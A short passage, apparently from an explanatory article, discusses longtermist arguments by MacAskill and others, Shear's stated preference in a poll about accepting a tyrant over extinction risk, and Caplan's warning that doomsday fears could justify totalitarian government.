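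*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that its case for prioritising the far future holds under several kinds of risk aversion, and that any plausible non-consequentialist theory supports a similar conclusion. This gives critics of consequentialism a reason to take the end of all value seriously, but it does not justify handing anyone over to a murderous regime. MacAskill says that *Better Futures* does not ask people to maximise the good by any means. Shear only said which outcome he would prefer, and a person can consider one outcome less terrible than another and still think it would be wrong to cause the less terrible one.

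Caplan had a more practical worry about acting on such preferences. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government that turns totalitarian. People answering the poll could assume that accepting the tyrant would spare them the coin flip, but a real tyrant could only promise that and would have every reason to overstate the danger.
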